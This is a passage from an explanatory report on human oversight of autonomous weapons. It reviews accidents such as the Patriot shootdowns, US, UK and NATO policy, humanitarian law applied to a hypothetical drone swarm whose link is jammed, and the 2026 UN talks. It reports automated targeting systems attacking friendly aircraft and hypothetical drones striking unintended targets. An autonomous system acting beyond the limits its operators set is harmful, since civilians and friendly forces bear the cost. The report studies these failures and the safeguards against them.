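| Capsized boat, June 2025 | The captain saw the danger | About three minutes | Nearby boats rescued the captain | Designers of the safety lock |
| Boat collision, July 2025 | One boat had stalled | Unpublished | No | Unpublished |
| Lake Erie | Apparently little about nearby traffic | Unclear | The remote pilot did not prevent it | NOAA and the vessel's manufacturer |
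| Minab | Reportedly relied on old images | Unpublished | No | Reportedly those responsible for the intelligence |

More time would not have prevented every failure. The Patriot crews had too little time, but the pilot on Lake Erie had a quiet watch and still was not keeping a proper lookout. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More time to respond would help a Patriot crew only if they were alert and had some way to check the software.

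Several accidents involved someone who did not know what state a machine was in. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, the officer at headquarters overlooked the automatic mode, and the operator on the dock did not mean to unlock the drone boat. Some remedies, such as a cockpit warning or a prominent display of the current mode, are cheap and probably a better investment than telling operators to be more careful.

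The interventions that most clearly worked came from people at the scene, who towed the idle boats and steered between the captain and the advancing drone. The sergeant has nobody beyond the bend who could do the same. A vehicle that will work where nobody can reach it needs a way to stop safely without help, and the operator has to test that method before the vehicle leaves.

In most of these cases, someone could have acted weeks or years earlier, though this does not settle who is legally responsible. Acting earlier also looks easier in hindsight than it was. Patriot had the same broad criteria for identifying missiles, and crews who trusted the system, when it stopped Iraqi missiles. If a missile had gotten through, an inquiry might have blamed the crew for hesitating.

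Records of close calls would make such judgments fairer. Hawley mentions reports that Patriot's automatic mode had nearly caused attacks on friendly aircraft in 1991, 12 years before the shootdowns. An armed force could log every case in which an operator overruled the software or came close to doing so, and check afterwards whether the operator or the software was right. It could then count successes as well as failures, and look for the causes of failures before anyone died.

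## Legal and policy requirements for human oversight

In most of the accidents, someone could have prevented the failure long before the crew faced it. Laws and policies are meant to establish in advance who must prevent such failures and how much of that work they may leave to software. The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

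### The American standard

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a person to approve every strike. American diplomats told a UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. For a sergeant with armed drones, it could mean confirming each target on video, or only deciding where, when and against what the drones may attack. The duties that go with the standard are more specific:

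- **Testing.** The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. If machine learning or an update changes how it operates, testers must check it again.
- **Limits.** The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for input.
- **Interface.** Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.
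- **Review.** Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent military need.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. Supervisors have the least time to think during such attacks, as the Patriot crews found.

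The directive also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses communications from choosing targets that no authorised operator has selected. An autonomous weapon that has passed the review may keep choosing targets. The same jamming could therefore stop one of the sergeant's drones from making new attacks but not another, depending on which approval each had received.

The directive is internal policy, so it binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the directive's definitions, because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant while the department was adding AI to more of them. The pressure on the reviewers is likely to grow. The defence secretary has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines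 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials were already working to deadlines for it.

### Other governments and NATO

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the limits within which the system operates. Britain therefore has a clearer prohibition than the United States but allows much the same range of arrangements.

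NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. Governability, the principle most relevant to supervision, includes being able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. It does not specify how quickly this must happen or how many vehicles one person may supervise.

Russia accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful. Türkiye expressed a similar view that month. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate rejects any reading of "control" that requires constant direct control in every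 phase of a weapon's use, and accepts navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised.

### The law of armed conflict when software reassigns targets

These policies are all subject to the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its rules on attacks appear most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to it, but the basic rules also bind states as customary law.

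Suppose the sergeant's drones now carry explosives and have orders to destroy the rocket launchers that have been shelling the road. The drones divide the launchers among themselves by auction, and if one drone is lost, another can take over its target.

The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects. When one drone passes a target to another, the second may hit a different object from the one identified. Drone A may have seen the rocket tubes clearly, but if it sends drone B only a position, and B is being spoofed, B could dive at a barn. B therefore has to recognise the launcher for itself. If doubt remains, the protocol requires attackers to presume that people are civilians and that objects normally put to civilian use, such as houses, are civilian. That presumption would cover the farm trailers if they looked like a shelter, whatever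 label the software gave them.

**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A reassignment can change both sides of this comparison. The sergeant may have accepted a strike near a farmhouse because the assigned drone carried a small charge. If that drone fails and the software sends one with a charge three times as large, the sergeant's judgment no longer covers the attack. Destroying the last launcher may also matter less once the others have been hit. Software can estimate the blast, but it cannot measure how many civilian lives a launcher is worth. A designer can avoid part of the problem by letting drones exchange only targets for which the sergeant has approved each drone's weapon.

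**Precautions** are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit the harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. With a working link, the sergeant can meet the last duty by watching and calling a drone back. If the link fails, the sergeant can no longer see that an attack should be stopped. The duty doesn't pass to the drone, because the law places obligations on states and people. More of the sergeant's duty therefore falls before launch, when the sergeant can still consider what will happen if the link fails. That failure is foreseeable in a valley where the enemy jams every day.

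All three judgments concern an attack, so it matters how much activity one approval covers. If it covers two strikes on a stretch of road within a ten-minute window, a person can assess them fairly concretely. An approval that lets 60 drones find and attack targets across a whole district until nightfall covers places, people and combinations of targets that nobody has considered.

### A bus enters the area

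The sergeant approves a mission with five limits. The drones may attack only rocket launchers, only inside a box two kilometres long and one kilometre wide, and only for 20 minutes. They may make at most two strikes, and a drone must break off its attack if it sees another vehicle near the target. After five minutes, jamming cuts the link to the sergeant. Four minutes later, a bus full of villagers drives into the box.

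| Limit | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A drone following a launcher into the village | Civilians entering the box |
| Time | An attack hours later, when the situation has changed | An attack in the remaining 11 minutes |
| Target type | An attack on a bus that the software recognises | An attack on a bus that it mistakes for a launcher |
| Number of strikes | A long series of mistakes | A mistake in the first two |
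| Abort rule | A strike beside a bus that the drone can see | A strike beside a bus behind trees or smoke |

Shortening the mission reduces the chance that a civilian vehicle will enter the box, and the sergeant can calculate by how much. If civilian vehicles enter at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one will arrive is about 28% during a 20-minute mission and about 8% during a five-minute one. These figures assume normal traffic, but shelling may have filled the road with fleeing families.

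The abort rule also needs to specify a distance. Suppose the explosion endangers anything within 50 metres, a drone cannot turn away in its last five seconds, and a bus is approaching the launcher at 15 metres per second. The bus covers 75 metres in that time, so the drone has to look for vehicles within 125 metres of the launcher. A rule that used only the 50-metre danger zone would allow a strike that hit the bus. The enemy can also exploit the rule by parking civilian vehicles beside launchers. That is unlawful, but the people in the vehicles keep their legal protection.

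A limit for the whole group may fail when the group splits. If jamming separates the six drones into two groups of three, neither group receives reports of the other's strikes, so each could make the two permitted strikes, for a total of four. The sergeant could instead assign the two permissions to two particular drones before launch. Jamming could then not raise the total, but the permissions would be lost if an enemy shot down those drones. Jamming can also block a warning. Drone A may detect the bus while drone B, on the other side of the jamming, prepares to attack, so B has to make its own check before it commits to the strike.

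The limit on target type works best for objects that are military regardless of how they are used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed restricting autonomous weapons to such "military objectives by nature", including tanks, missiles and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it. If the sergeant's list had included "vehicles carrying soldiers", the villagers' bus might have been a lawful target that morning, and the drones would have had no way to learn that its status had changed. A launcher is very unlikely to become a civilian object between approval and attack, though civilians may still be standing next to it.

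The most useful addition to the sergeant's plan would be a sixth limit that applies when the link is broken. For example, drones out of contact could finish an attack on a launcher the sergeant had already confirmed, but not begin one on a launcher they found themselves. This would prevent attacks on targets that no person had ever looked at, though it would not protect a bus that drove up to a confirmed launcher.

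In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone in a European test had chosen its own target and bombed it successfully, relying on a map that a person had drawn. Like the sergeant's box, the map limited where the drone could look, but the software decided what to hit there.

A successful hit is also poor evidence of how the drone would handle the bus, where the hard part is holding fire. To test that, evaluators would have to drive buses and other civilian vehicles into the area, some of them partly hidden, and count how often the drone held fire. They would need many trials, because a drone that wrongly attacked one bus in seven would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops during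 the 2026 UN talks in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios. Such workshops can reveal missing limits, but only trials like those with the buses can show whether a drone stays within them.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Advocates of the concept point out that people who launch an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. They also distrust human approval that is only nominal. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports wording that would count a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation. Otherwise, a government could avoid the rules by adding an approval step that operators always complete.

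Supervising many vehicles at speed can leave a person too little time to judge each report before approving it. If six drones each report a possible target every two minutes, the sergeant supervising them has 20 seconds for each report and no time for anything else. With 60 drones, the sergeant would have two seconds. In the laboratory, students made mistakes even with up to 25 seconds for each choice.

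The argument is sound at those rates, but it depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of vehicles. If sixty drones together report one target an hour, the operator has plenty of time to study it. A rule based on the rate of decisions would limit how many approvals a person may give in an hour, or require the software to hold further targets until somebody is free. The argument also weakens the case for individual approval as a safeguard. If an operator approves targets too quickly to check them, careful limits on place, time and target type may protect civilians better than approval over a live video link.

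Governments that resist a strict requirement similarly argue that people can exercise control through the weapon's design, the limits they set and the decision to deploy it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair of the UN expert group asked in 2025 whether control could be exercised indirectly, before the system selects a target. The bus case partly supports this view, since several of the sergeant's limits kept working after the link failed.

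Limits set in advance are only as good as the knowledge of the people who set them. Patriot's criteria for an enemy missile limited the type of target it could engage, but a friendly aircraft met them. In the Minab case, officials reportedly blamed old satellite images, and a boundary drawn on an old image would repeat its errors. Control in advance is therefore strongest in places that change slowly and contain few civilians, such as open sea, and weakest in a town from which people are fleeing. It also leaves open who checks the limits. A commander who approves a box of 100 square kilometres because it is the software's default has exercised no more judgment than an operator who presses "approve" every two seconds.

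Opponents of a required live link add that the enemy could exploit it, because if drones may attack only while connected, a jammer protects every launcher within its range. This is a real military disadvantage, and front-line crews in Ukraine have responded with software that completes an attack after the link fails. However, the size of the disadvantage depends on what the rule forbids. The sergeant's sixth limit would still let a drone complete an attack on a confirmed target after losing its link. Jamming could then prevent new attacks but could not remove human judgment from them. Fibre-optic drones can also maintain a live link without radio, though each needs its own pilot.

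Both camps would probably accept the sergeant's mission, a short operation against rocket launchers in an empty valley, if there were a rule for what to do when the link breaks. They disagree far more about weapons that attack people. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. Such a weapon would have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and limits on where and when it operates do little to help with that.

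### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group drafted "elements" that a future agreement might contain. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, proposed limits close to those on the sergeant's list. States would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, and people would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would have to destroy or disable itself. A timer that lands the drones after 20 minutes could therefore replace a radio command.

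The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. It keeps a requirement for human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on weakening the text. It no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). These cuts affect operators like the sergeant, who rely on limits set in advance and have to predict how the drones will behave after the link fails. An investigator would also need traceable records to find out why a target had passed from one drone to another.

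The definition of an autonomous weapon distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets, which matters for groups of vehicles. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair clarified late on that a specific group means targets that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. With a class, the system decides which objects to attack, so it remains within the definition. If the sergeant picks out four launchers and the drones decide only which of them attacks which launcher, a person has determined the targets, but if the sergeant orders them to attack "launchers in the valley", the software determines them. The human-drawn map in the Swedish test would not take that drone outside the definition either, since the December draft covers systems for which an operator sets the target's parameters.

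The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. Drones that can find and attack targets by themselves might therefore count as autonomous weapons even on a mission where the sergeant picked every target. Lawyers will probably have to reconcile the two explanations.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate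 binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule allows a few opponents to block one. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but in March the expert group's chair already expected states to miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

The December 2025 draft does not mention swarms. A swarm could fall under its definition, which covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, but several provisions are ambiguous when a weapon consists of many vehicles. The limit on engagements could apply to each drone or to the whole group, so a limit of two could allow six drones either twelve strikes or two. Deactivation in good time could mean stopping every drone or only those within radio range. It is also unclear whether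 passing a target from one drone to another changes the mission significantly. According to the 3 September transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair adopted the word "material" for such changes during the final negotiations because terms like "substantially" were too vague. Passing a target to an identical drone is probably not a material change, but passing it to one that would triple the size of the explosion near a farmhouse should be.
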